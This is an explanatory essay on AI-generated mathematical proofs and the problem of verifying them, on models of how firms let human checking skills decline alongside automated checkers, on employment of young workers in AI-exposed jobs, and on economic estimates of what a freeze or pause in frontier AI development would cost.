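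The writing in these proofs has also slowed mathematicians down. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was kinder about the papers he looked at and thought they cited other people's work better.

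AI can now produce these proofs much faster than people can check them by hand. If a specialist needs one 40-hour week to check a result that took the equivalent of three hours to produce, checking takes about 13 times as long. Henry Wilton, who cares about at least 13 of the problems, expects that going through just those proofs will take months.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. The problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI said an internal model had proved that a smooth solution to the three-dimensional equations can break down in finite time by developing a singularity.

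OpenAI said the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that the company's own formalisation and verification took another 17 hours (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). In October, press reports still called the solution a claim.

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. A Lean proof cannot settle the dispute because it does not record where an idea came from. The source of the ideas also affects how much mathematicians depend on the model. If the main ideas came from people, those people could presumably take them further without it.

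### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians have previously been sure that a theorem was true without understanding why. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours.

They reasoned that if some maps needed five colours, one of those maps would have the fewest regions. They drew up a list of nearly 2,000 patterns and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. The computer then checked that none of the patterns could occur in it. The smallest map therefore cannot exist, which means that no map needs five colours.

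A reader can follow this plan in a few minutes and still not know why four colours are enough, because each of the nearly 2,000 patterns fails for its own reasons and no one can hold them all in mind. Another team shortened the list to 633 in the 1990s, and Georges Gonthier later had a proof assistant, a program similar to Lean, check the whole argument. This removed any reasonable doubt about the theorem without making it easier to understand.

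In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the four colour theorem, which stood for 11 years until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Although the proof was wrong, other people could read it and reuse its main idea. Heawood used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough for any map, and Appel and Haken built on it too.

The 1976 proof also made discharging, its technique for showing that the list of patterns is complete, a standard tool in the study of networks. Appel and Haken had done most of the discharging by hand. The part they left to the computer was much less useful for proving other theorems.

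### Thurston's argument

The Fields medalist William Thurston discussed the computer proof of the four-colour theorem in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought the proof was controversial because people wanted to understand it as well as know that the theorem was true, and that doubts about its correctness had little to do with the controversy. He believed mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only one way to do that.

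Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. In the 1970s he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the field, and some told students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought plenty of interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard for outsiders to absorb and did not convey how he thought about the subject. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his methods, and many others built on them.

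One man's account of his own field clearly resembles the events of October 2026, though it is weak evidence for a general rule. Tom's Hardware reports that Buckmaster told Business Insider the release seemed to have wiped out the research programmes of many early-career mathematicians. The mathematician Henry Bradford worries that bright young people may no longer have enough incentive to spend years learning the craft. If he is right, never-skilling would occur across a whole profession, even though no student had handed any work to an AI.

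Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, describes a related loss in a comment reproduced by Willison. He says even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now prompt a massive AI effort to "flatten it" before the original project reaches its full potential. A project that takes years usually produces new tools and questions, and a quick answer may remove the reason to look for them.

### Using a theorem without knowing its proof

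A good reply to Thurston is that a reliable theorem is useful even to people who do not know its proof, and most mathematicians already depend on such theorems. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, has a proof of roughly 10,000 pages. Very few people have read it all, but many use the result. If the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, number theorists can likewise use it to estimate more precisely how many primes lie below a given number, whether a person or an AI proved it.

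An explanation of a proof can also come after the proof itself. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences on major results by AI, and it has promised clearer papers in future releases. Hundreds of specialists now have a strong reason to study these proofs, and they may find simpler ones.

I think the reply is right about using theorems but too optimistic about explaining them. The four-colour theorem is famous and easy to state, yet after 50 years nobody has found a proof short enough to check by hand. A less famous result, one of hundreds, may never attract anyone willing to spend a year understanding it. Researchers in the field may still use it, but they will not know whether a small change to its assumptions would make it fail.

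### What would remain without the model

Mathematicians outside OpenAI have never had access to the model, so their position would be much the same if it vanished. They have the theorems, the manuscripts, the Lean proofs and summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the 372 families.

The Lean proofs can be checked without the model that wrote them. Anyone can run them again in 20 years if somebody has kept the right versions of Lean and its library. If the model were no longer available, mathematicians could still be almost as certain of a theorem that has a Lean proof and a statement that experts have checked. A result with no Lean proof and an unreadable manuscript would be much harder to trust, since there may be nobody to ask about a doubtful step.

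The ability to extend the methods is less secure. Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, had tried many times to use ChatGPT to settle one of the problems before OpenAI's internal model produced a claimed solution. Someone who wants to prove the next case must therefore get the idea from the manuscript, find it independently or wait for a comparable model. This is dependence but not deskilling, since nobody could prove these theorems before. As with the Finnish accountants, someone who can follow the steps may not know what to do in an unusual case.

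OpenAI could make this easier by publishing more about how it got the results. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI did not release its prompts, although the independent advisory group it consulted recommended doing so. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would help people see where the model's methods stop working.

Other AI models may help people read the manuscripts, but their explanations need checking too. The mathematician writing in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results a "serious hallucination". A reader can't tell from that answer whether the result is wrong or the older model failed to follow a correct proof.

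In at least one reported case, a person has improved on an AI proof. The mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface grows only barely faster than n. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved this. Tim Gowers and Will Sawin verified the proof, and Sawin then sharpened it to show that the number can grow like n to the power 1.014, according to TensorFeed. He probably needed to understand the argument to do that. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the disproof has inspired further work, but the company has an interest in saying so.

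In OpenAI's October release, Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his, which is to replace one kind of geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. The idea was originally his, so he did not learn a new method from the model. But he now knows two more places where it works, and he can look for others without the model's help.

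## Why a firm may let its checking skills run down

Studying an AI's proof takes time that a mathematician could spend on something else, and so does keeping a company's staff in practice. Suppose an insurer employs reviewers to look for one kind of mistake in claim decisions, such as a misread exclusion clause. The reviewers use an automated checker that usually works but sometimes fails. Without the checker, practised reviewers catch more mistakes than unpractised ones. But practice is slower and more expensive than leaving most of the work to the checker, so the insurer has to decide how much skill is worth paying for.

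Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of how a firm decides whether to maintain its checking skills. The managers in the model know that unused skills fade, and they weigh the cost of maintaining them against the harm from mistakes they expect to miss. They may still let the skills fade, which can leave the firm as exposed as the Finnish accounting company, whose managers had not noticed the loss.

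### Why a better checker makes skill worth less

In the model, K is the reviewers' skill, G is the precision of the checker (how much it reveals about whether a mistake is present), and m is the chance of missing a mistake. Raising either K or G lowers m. The main result depends on how the two interact:

∂²m / ∂K ∂G > 0

Extra skill reduces misses, so the effect of K on m is negative. A positive cross-derivative means that this effect moves towards zero as G rises, so an extra unit of skill prevents fewer misses when the checker is better, as long as the checker is working.

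Suppose the insurer trains its reviewers, raising their skill from 2 to 3 on the scale in Gan and Gan's model. Without a checker, the share of mistakes they catch rises from 44 to 56 percent. With the weakest of the model's three checkers, it rises from 68 to 76 percent, and with the best, from 99.6 to 99.7 percent. The training costs the same in each case, so a firm with the best checker has much less reason to pay for it.

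Some tools give a firm more reason to keep its checking skills, because they produce evidence that only an expert can interpret. Skill and a checking tool can also reinforce each other when the evidence is weak and the firm tolerates very few false alarms. In the model, this can happen only if reviewers wrongly flag fewer than about 2.3 percent of sound decisions.

### Before and after the checker fails

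Gan and Gan calculated what a firm would do with each of their three checkers if the firm bore all the harm from missed mistakes. The table shows the result when the checker fails after working for a long time.

| | Weakest checker | Intermediate checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Reviewers' skill (K) | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Mistakes caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
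| Mistakes caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| After 1 period without it | 75.6% | 56.7% | 36.2% |
| After 5 periods | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| After 10 periods | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the firm gives up routine practice and keeps only a little training. When the checker fails, the firm's reviewers catch 21.5 percent of mistakes, not much more than the 12.6 percent that untrained people would catch.

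The firm starts retraining at once, and the gap between the best and weakest checkers shrinks from 53.5 percentage points to 14.5 after five periods and about 6 after ten. The model does not specify how long a period is. The insurer's reviewers would be well below their potential for about a week if a period is a day, but for most of a year if it is a month.

The better checker is still worth buying in this example. Over a long run of working and failed periods, the firm with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of mistakes, compared with 15.0 percent for the firm with the weakest. During failures alone, the firm with the best checker misses more, at 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent. An insurer that can correct a wrong decision later may reasonably accept this. The better checker would be a poor choice if mistakes during a failure did much more damage, or were more common because the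 same system change had both disabled the checker and introduced errors.

Gan and Gan chose these parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from any workplace. For example, they assume that reviewers lose 15 percent of their skill each period and that the checker is down a fifth of the time. The colonoscopy studies cannot confirm the mechanism either, because they did not record how hospitals changed their training after installing AI. The model is good evidence that a sensible firm could choose a weak reserve, but it cannot show how many firms do.

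### Accepting more false alarms

When the checker fails, reviewers can catch more mistakes immediately by becoming more suspicious. The table assumes that they wrongly flag 5 percent of sound decisions. Signal detection theory separates suspicion from *sensitivity*, or d′, which is how well reviewers can tell faulty decisions from sound ones:

d′ = z(share of mistakes caught) − z(share of sound decisions flagged)

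Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell-shaped normal curve, with 50% at zero. For reviewers who have just lost the best checker, z(21.5%) is −0.789 and z(5%) is −1.645, so d′, the difference between them, is about 0.856.

Now suppose they flag 20 percent of sound decisions, for which z is −0.842. Their sensitivity has not changed, so z for the share of mistakes caught is 0.856 − 0.842, or 0.014. They therefore catch about 50.6 percent of mistakes, more than twice as many as before, without any improvement in skill.

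But they also flag 200 of every 1,000 sound decisions instead of 50, and somebody has to recheck those. An insurer could probably tolerate the delay for a few days.

### Skill that has to last until training works

In the illustration, retraining starts to help after one period, but real trainees may take much longer. Gan and Gan separately calculate how a longer delay affects the reserve. They assume that the firm needs a skill level of 1 throughout a failure, reviewers lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect.

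A firm that starts with exactly 1 meets the requirement at first, but its skill then falls to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. To still have 1 in the last period before the training counts, it needs to start with

1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

The firm therefore needs about 37 percent more skill than the task requires. With the 15 percent loss from the earlier illustration, it would need about 63 percent more (1 / 0.85³ ≈ 1.63). It needs less if some trainees are already due to qualify during the failure, or if checking by hand keeps the reviewers in practice.

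This calculation is more robust than the illustration because it does not depend on how managers make decisions. An insurer needs to know only how much skill the work requires, how fast that skill fades and how long training takes. A plan to retrain people after the checker fails does not improve the decisions they make before they are retrained.

A checker's average uptime is also a poor guide to how much skill a firm should keep in reserve. Two checkers may each be down 20 percent of the time, one at random and the other in long spells. In the model, if failures are random, the first unit of skill is worth 2.46 whether or not the checker is working today. If failures come in long spells, that unit is worth 4.38 during a failure and 1.98 while the checker is working, because a checker that works today will probably work tomorrow. The firm therefore has more reason to train people once a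 long failure has begun, and less reason to train them in advance, than it would if failures were random.

### Firms that bear only part of the harm

An insurer may not pay for all the damage its mistakes cause, for example because some claimants it wrongly refuses will never complain. In the illustration, a firm that has the intermediate checker and bears 30 percent of the harm keeps a skill level of 0.57 instead of 2.46. When the checker fails, the firm's reviewers catch 23 percent of mistakes instead of 50 percent.

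Making the firm liable for more of the harm would give it a reason to keep more skill, but the firm that catches only 21.5 percent of mistakes already bears all the harm. A regulator or client who wants a certain level of protection during every failure has to ask for it explicitly.

Suppose a rule requires reviewers to be able to catch at least half of all mistakes whenever the checker fails. If the firm bears all the harm, this adds nothing to its costs with the two weaker checkers, because it would have kept enough skill anyway. With the best checker, the rule adds 0.106 to a cost of 0.701 per period, or about 15 percent. The total of 0.807 is still well below the 1.203 the firm would pay with the intermediate checker, so the rule would not make the best checker a bad purchase.

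Such a detection requirement has the practical advantage that nobody has to estimate how often the checker will fail. Unlike the legal minimums for pilots and reactor operators, which mostly count hours or landings, it would let a firm use whatever practice worked best. But the firm would need a reliable way to test its reviewers.

### Testing the reviewers and the checker

Gan and Gan recommend testing reviewers on planted errors with and without the checker, and also scoring the checker alone on the same cases. In the model, the square of the reviewers' sensitivity (d′) with the checker equals the square of their sensitivity alone plus the square of the checker's. The reviewers with the intermediate checker have a d′ of 1.645 alone and 2.993 with the checker, which gives squares of about 2.71 and 8.96. The difference of 6.25 is the square of the checker's own d′, 2.5.

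If real reviewers gained only 3 from a checker that scored 6.25, they would be failing to use much of what it offered. They might be deferring to it instead of combining its evidence with their own, which would be automation bias. Or the checker might be catching the same mistakes they do. The total does not distinguish between these explanations, but comparing the reviewers' answers on cases where the checker is wrong would help.

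Repeating the checker's own test can reveal a silent failure. If the insurer introduces a new type of policy, the checker may keep producing confident results while missing most of the new mistakes. A fall in its score on recent cases would show this before anyone reported an outage.

These tests need many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound decisions, the standard error of the reviewers' squared sensitivity is about 0.8, while the skill lost in one period lowers it by only 0.37. The firm could easily mistake chance variation for a loss of skill, or miss a real loss. It would do better to test several reviewers together or wait longer between tests.

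Counting reviewers is easier but can be misleading. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, more than doubled its list of reviewers between 2024 and 2025, while submissions rose by 60 percent. But the number of area chairs, who weigh conflicting reviews and help make decisions, rose by only 32 percent, so each had more papers to handle.

Gan and Gan suggest an experiment to find out whether better checkers cause skill to fade. Different teams would get a checker at randomly chosen times, and everyone would periodically be tested without it. Some teams, also chosen at random, could receive extra training. If the training kept their skill up at modest cost, relying on the checker would be much less worrying.

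### Skill that matters only when AI fails

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) assumes instead that the AI does the task better than the worker, so a worker who steps in while the AI is working makes the result worse. In this model, if workers cannot leave the firm, their skill is useful to it only when the AI fails.

The two models give different results when an AI becomes more accurate but fails just as often. In the model by Singh and colleagues, the firm keeps the same amount of skill, because accuracy does not affect how often it needs people. It would keep less only if the AI failed less often. In Gan and Gan's model, the firm lets skill run down, because its reviewers also contribute while the checker works. Gan and Gan's assumption fits the insurer better if reviewers catch some mistakes the checker misses, while the model by Singh and colleagues fits people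 who only take over after a breakdown.

Singh and colleagues also calculate what share of the work has to go through a worker to keep her skill steady. The share is γ / (φπ + γ), where γ is how quickly her skill fades, φ is how quickly she learns and π is how often the AI fails. With γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, values from one of their examples, it is 55 percent if the AI fails half the time and 92 percent if it fails 5 percent of the time. More reliable AI makes her skill harder to maintain and also gives the firm less reason to maintain it. Bainbridge made a similar argument about industrial plants.

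### Who pays for skills that workers can take with them

A firm may also hesitate to train people who could leave. Singh and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1962 that a competitive firm cannot recover the cost of general training, because other employers would pay the trained worker just as much. Workers therefore pay for this training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn.

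Singh and colleagues consider firms that must pay standard wages and so cannot pass on the cost in this way. In one example with two identical firms, one keeps its workers fully involved and the other leaves as much as possible to AI. Workers can then change jobs, so the second firm benefits from skills it did not pay for. It earns 7.732 per worker, while the firm that trained the workers earns 7.465.

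The example shows that free-riding can be profitable, but it is not a forecast. The AI in it fails 72 percent of the time at first and 48 percent later, which few firms would tolerate. The difference in earnings is also under 4 percent.

Workers' freedom to leave may even encourage a firm to train them, because many want a job that improves their skills. If they care enough about this, the firm can attract them by keeping them involved in the work. But it will mainly want people who are already nearly as good as the AI, since involving them reduces output less. In this model, a firm whose workers cannot leave instead concentrates on the least skilled, who need the fewest resources to reach a useful level.

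Some employers already make room for practice. Singh and colleagues mention that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI. This probably costs Shell little, though Singh and colleagues do not say whether it preserves the employees' skills.

### Juniors who learn from experts

New employees learn much of their job by working next to someone who is good at it. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which juniors do routine work for an expert and eventually become as skilled. Machines can do some of the routine work better, so using them raises output immediately. But the best experts then need fewer juniors, so fewer people learn from them.

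Suppose an excellent accountant has four juniors, and software takes over half of their work. She keeps two, and the other two find jobs with a mediocre accountant who previously could not find anyone to hire. All four still have jobs and get practice, but only two now learn from an excellent accountant, so the next generation will have two excellent accountants instead of four. Growth can therefore slow even though no entry-level jobs disappear.

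The juniors would gain from paying to stay with the better accountant, but they have no savings and cannot borrow against skills they haven't learned yet. They can offer only their labour, even unpaid, and the software has made that labour less valuable. The accountant has no reason to consider what they would have earned later, so she takes on fewer juniors than would be best for the economy.

Software could also have the opposite effect. If it saves the expert enough time, she may take on more clients and need more juniors. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but this evidence does not cover the jobs people take next. Anecdotally, some graduates are going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. The assumption that juniors always reach their mentor's level also probably overstates how much the choice of mentor matters.

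### Knowledge that no firm owns

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) extends the worry from workplaces to the knowledge a society shares. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A good decision requires both. People who study their own case also add a little to general knowledge, for example when a programmer fixes a fault and posts the solution online. Everyone benefits from the post, but the programmer was mainly trying to fix the program.

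In the model, an AI that gives good advice about particular cases improves each person's decisions today. People therefore put less effort into working things out and add less to general knowledge. The world keeps changing, so old knowledge also loses value. As general knowledge shrinks, studying a case becomes less useful, and people make even less effort. If the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge can eventually disappear, and without it the AI's advice becomes useless.

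The collapse can sustain itself only if people respond very strongly to incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues put the threshold at an elasticity of 4, meaning that effort falls about 4 percent when the return to effort falls 1 percent. If the return halved, effort would drop by about 94 percent, compared with 50 percent at an elasticity of 1. Below the threshold, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but the loss does not reinforce itself in the same way.

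The critique *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) notes that the paper does not measure this elasticity. It also objects to the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge. OpenAI's mathematical proofs support this objection if they are correct and people can use them. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI that produces some knowledge of its own. In that case, general knowledge never falls to zero, but it can still settle at a low level unless AI fully replaces what people would have discovered.

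They cite evidence that people contribute less to the programming site Stack Overflow because they ask AI instead. This is the kind of loss the model describes, but the fall in activity may overstate it, since many of the missing questions may already have had good answers on the site.

According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, the best policy in the model is a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, and then a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. The critique calls deliberately imprecise AI politically and competitively infeasible, with some exceptions. That seems right, since few patients would accept worse advice today to protect future medical knowledge. Sharing more widely what people learn is a safer policy, because in the model it always makes people better off. Insurers could, for instance, pool anonymous examples of mistakes their checkers missed.

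### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

If firms are cutting back on training, one might expect them to hire fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, examined American payroll records up to June 2026. They found no sign that AI was eliminating jobs across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, compared with a gap of 15 percent in July 2025.

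Employment in the exposed jobs had fallen by about 11 percent since November 2022, while employment in the other jobs had grown by about 10 percent. That left a relative gap of 19 percent (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), roughly half of which comes from growth in the other jobs. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Economists disagree about what caused the employment gap for young workers in jobs exposed to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their first results in 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The researchers reply that the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. It also remains when they leave out technology firms or adjust for exposure to interest rates and remote work. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate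 tasks, which the rival explanations do not obviously predict. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the US and the UK.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys, and estimates that adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the choice of method. AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap, but nobody knows how much of it.

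One new finding fits the concern about training. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, but has risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from practice and mentoring. Firms may be hiring fewer of the people who would need to gain that practical knowledge next.

The payroll data measure jobs, not skill. A graduate who isn't hired by an insurer may learn just as much elsewhere, and one who is hired may learn little because an AI does the difficult part. In Ide's model, skill could decline even if the number of junior jobs stayed the same. To find out whether skill is declining, researchers would have to record whom young workers learn from and test what they can do without AI after a few years.

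## What would remain if AI models stopped improving

An insurer that has let its reviewers' skills decline is in trouble when its automated checker fails. But if AI models stopped improving, the checker would keep working, and the insurer would lose only the improvements it had expected. The size of that loss depends on how much more people could get out of existing models.

### What could still improve

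The claims handler from the earlier example scored 60 on her own and 80 with an AI assistant. If AI models stopped improving, she would still score 80 with the assistant, and her employer could look for ways to raise that score.

On 1 September, Guthmann (2026) asked in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* how much economic growth and progress in AI capabilities the world would lose if developers stopped or greatly slowed the training of the most advanced ("frontier") models. He imagined that everyone could download a model as good as Claude Fable or OpenAI's Astra, and listed what people could still change. The insurance examples are invented.

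| What could still change | What an insurer might do |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (a small amount of further training) | Train the model on its own past claims |
| The harness (software that gives a model tools and instructions) | Make the assistant look up the current policy before it answers |
| APIs (connections that let other programs use the model) | Send new files to the assistant automatically |
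| Workflows and company structure | Pay simple claims at once and give handlers only the unusual ones |
| Efficiency | Store the model's work on a long policy so that it need not process the text again for every claim |

Fine-tuning makes it hard to say where a freeze begins. Guthmann suggests, as a placeholder, that each team might use a hundredth of the original training compute per year. At that rate, a hundred teams would together use as much compute in one year as the original training run, spread over a hundred versions of the model. If some of those versions turned out to be much more capable, progress would not really have stopped. Guthmann raises this possibility but does not estimate how likely it is.

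A freeze is also stricter than what many people in AI now call pacing, which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as moderating when developers build AIs above a given level of capability. A freeze prevents better models from arriving for as long as it lasts, rather than only delaying them.

### Compared with today or with continued progress

Suppose that three years into a freeze, better software and workflows have raised the handler's score from 80 to 84, and that newer models would have raised it to 90. She is 4 points above today's score but 6 points below where continued progress would have put her. Her unaided score is 60, so she has 24 of the 30 points that AI could have added, or 80 percent.

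An employer deciding whether to keep paying for the assistant needs the first comparison, while a government considering a freeze needs the second and an estimate of the harm the freeze would prevent.

The difference matters most for benefits that present models cannot deliver. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he was convinced that AI would eventually be the most effective way to speed up medical research. A treatment that only a future model could help find is not counted in the first comparison, but it could be the largest loss in the second.

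### An investor's estimate of a two-year pause

In May 2026 an investor worried about his own AI shares published a model of what a pause would do to the economy. In his scenario, an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028. The limit applies to large data centres and roughly matches the best AI released in 2026. Progress slows to a fifth of its normal speed, and spending on training falls by 90 percent, which makes computing cheaper for people who run existing models. Training then resumes, but regulation holds progress to half of what it would otherwise be.

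AI revenue in 2027 is $930 billion with or without the pause. After that the two paths separate:

| Year | Revenue with the pause ($ trillion) | Revenue without it ($ trillion) | With the pause, as a share of without | With the pause, as a multiple of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.91 | 1.52 | 60% | 0.98 |
| 2029 | 1.22 | 2.43 | 50% | 1.3 |
| 2030 | 1.67 | 3.84 | 43% | 1.8 |
| 2035 | 7.39 | 32.42 | 23% | 7.9 |
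| 2040 | 25.97 | 200.55 | 13% | 28 |

Revenue falls by 2 percent in the first year and grows by a third in the second, while the pause is still in force. By 2040 it is 28 times its 2027 level, but only 13 percent of what it would have been without the pause. Someone could use these figures to argue either that the pause did little harm or that it was a disaster.

Only the rows for 2028 and 2029 describe the pause itself. By 2040 developers have been training new models again for ten years, so the 13 percent mainly reflects slower progress after the pause. The investor's estimates for share prices also suggest that slower progress afterward matters more than the length of the pause. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would immediately fall by 27.5 percent with a one-year pause and 29.6 percent with a four-year pause. It would fall by 24.5 percent if rules after the pause held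 progress to 75 percent of its unregulated rate, and by 30.3 percent if they held it to 30 percent.

One of his settings, "training dependence", comes close to measuring how much existing models are worth by themselves. It represents how much of AI's near-term economic value requires new frontier training runs. He reports its effect on share prices but not on revenue:

| Training dependence | Immediate change in the S&P 500 | Immediate change in the largest cloud and internet companies |
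|---|---|---|
| Low (0.25) | −22.2% | −26.3% |
| Medium (0.5) | −27.8% | −34.1% |
| High (0.8) | −31.2% | −38.9% |

The index loses more than a fifth of its value even at the low setting, where most near-term value comes from using and refining existing models. It falls this far because share prices depend on profits that investors expect many years ahead, including profits from models that nobody has built. The insurer's assistant would still work as well after the crash.

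These are one investor's assumptions, and he calls some of them "fairly arbitrary". Without a pause, he assumes economic growth rises to 30 percent a year by 2040, which he describes as closer to what markets might predict in 2028 than to his own forecast. AI revenue in 2040 exceeds the world economy's entire output today. One line of his results shows AI companies losing $840 trillion in market value, although the companies in his table are worth only $72 trillion in total before the pause. (His share-price estimates use much smaller losses.) The percentages therefore deserve little trust, but revenue from existing tools could plausibly grow each year while falling further behind what newer tools would have brought in.

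Revenue is also a poor measure of how much people benefit. If the price of the assistant halved and the insurer used it just as much, the developer's revenue from the insurer would halve, but the handlers would get the same help. Someone who runs a free model on their own computer may benefit a lot without adding to AI revenue.

### What wider use of existing models could add

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models three possible paths for the American economy up to 2030. None of them assumes a freeze in AI progress. Even in the "modest" scenario, the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects grows from 14 to 20 percent, and only the gain per task stays fixed.

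Their formula can still give a rough idea of a freeze, because it separates what AI can do from how widely people use it:

rise in productivity ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

Here m is the share of tasks that AI affects, weighted by pay, and d is the share of times people use AI when they do those tasks. The variable a is the gain each time, measured in logarithms, so 0.30 means that costs fall by about 26 percent. The 0.6 is labour's share of national income. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues set m at 14 percent and d at 10 percent, so AI plays a part in only 1.4 percent of the work.

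One can imitate a freeze by holding m and a at their mid-2026 values and letting only d rise as it does in each scenario. The results below use the paper's numbers but do not appear in it. They show how much AI raises productivity compared with an economy without it.

| Scenario | Mid-2026 | 2030, same models used more widely | 2030, models also improve | Same models, as a share of improving ones |
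|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 70% |
| Substantial | 0.29% | 1.2% | 3.2% | 36% |
| Extreme | 0.38% | 2.3% | 14.4% | 16% |

Little would be lost in a freeze if new models would not have been much better. In the modest scenario, existing models add twice as much in 2030 as in mid-2026, which is 70 percent of what improving models would add. In the extreme scenario, they add six times as much as in mid-2026, but only 16 percent of what improving models would add.

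The 14 percent probably understates what existing models can do. It is based on tasks for which people made significant use of Claude at work in late 2025. Tasks with little use counted as zero, and use that only assisted a person counted as half. If the same models could help with 20 percent of tasks, the share in the substantial scenario would rise from 36 to 52 percent.

On the other hand, use might spread more slowly without better models, since some firms are waiting for AI to become reliable enough for their work. In the substantial scenario, d rises to 40 percent by 2030, which was also the median forecast in Korinek and colleagues' survey of 10,980 American adults. If a freeze held d to 20 percent, the share would be 18 percent instead of 36.

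*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, describes a "Tool World" in which AI assists people but never fully replaces them. In this scenario, AI adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to economic growth. Tool World differs from a freeze because it limits how independently AI works while developers keep making it more capable. A model frozen in 2026 could still do some tasks without a person, so the RAND figure is not an upper limit on the growth AI would add after a freeze.

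### Why so much potential use has not happened

In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues cite. The share was 32 percent when weighted by employment, because larger firms were more likely to use AI. But a firm counts as a user even if its staff use AI for very little of their work, so Korinek and colleagues set d at only 10 percent.

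Firms that use AI heavily may also get less from it than their activity suggests. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of code changes per developer roughly doubled as AI use spread, but that number does not measure how much more the software is worth to customers.

If another software company writes three times as much code with AI but releases only one and a half times as many programs, it is writing twice as much code per program.

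Limited use and such a gap could mean that existing models have a lot of unused value. Factories that bought electric motors in the late nineteenth century often used them only to replace the steam engine, and gained much more decades later, when they rearranged the machines. Similarly, the software company may produce code faster than its staff can review it or decide what to build. During a freeze, it could hire more reviewers or change how it plans its products, and releases might catch up.

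The models may instead be less useful than they look. The extra code may not be worth releasing. A company that tries an agent may find that its staff spend as much time correcting the agent's output as it saves them. If so, a freeze would soon end most of the growth in value, because companies with suitable work would already have adopted AI and the others would have good reasons not to.

The evidence so far doesn't settle this, and the obvious measures can mislead. A company's profits can stay flat even when AI is useful, because competition may force it to pass its savings on to customers. AI may also make its releases better rather than more frequent. The evidence on jobs is similarly unclear. AI has had little visible effect on jobs overall, but Korinek and colleagues point out that this could mean either that the effects will remain small or that large effects have only just begun.

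The same question applies to the gain per task. Korinek and colleagues use starting values of 0.30 to 0.45, which reflect field trials and leading firms. An estimate from people's conversations with Claude was 1.6, or a cost reduction of about 80 percent. Part of the gap may exist because companies have not yet organised their work around AI, and they could close that part during a freeze. Another part may come from the time people spend checking and correcting the output after the conversation ends. Better workflows might reduce that time but are unlikely to eliminate it.

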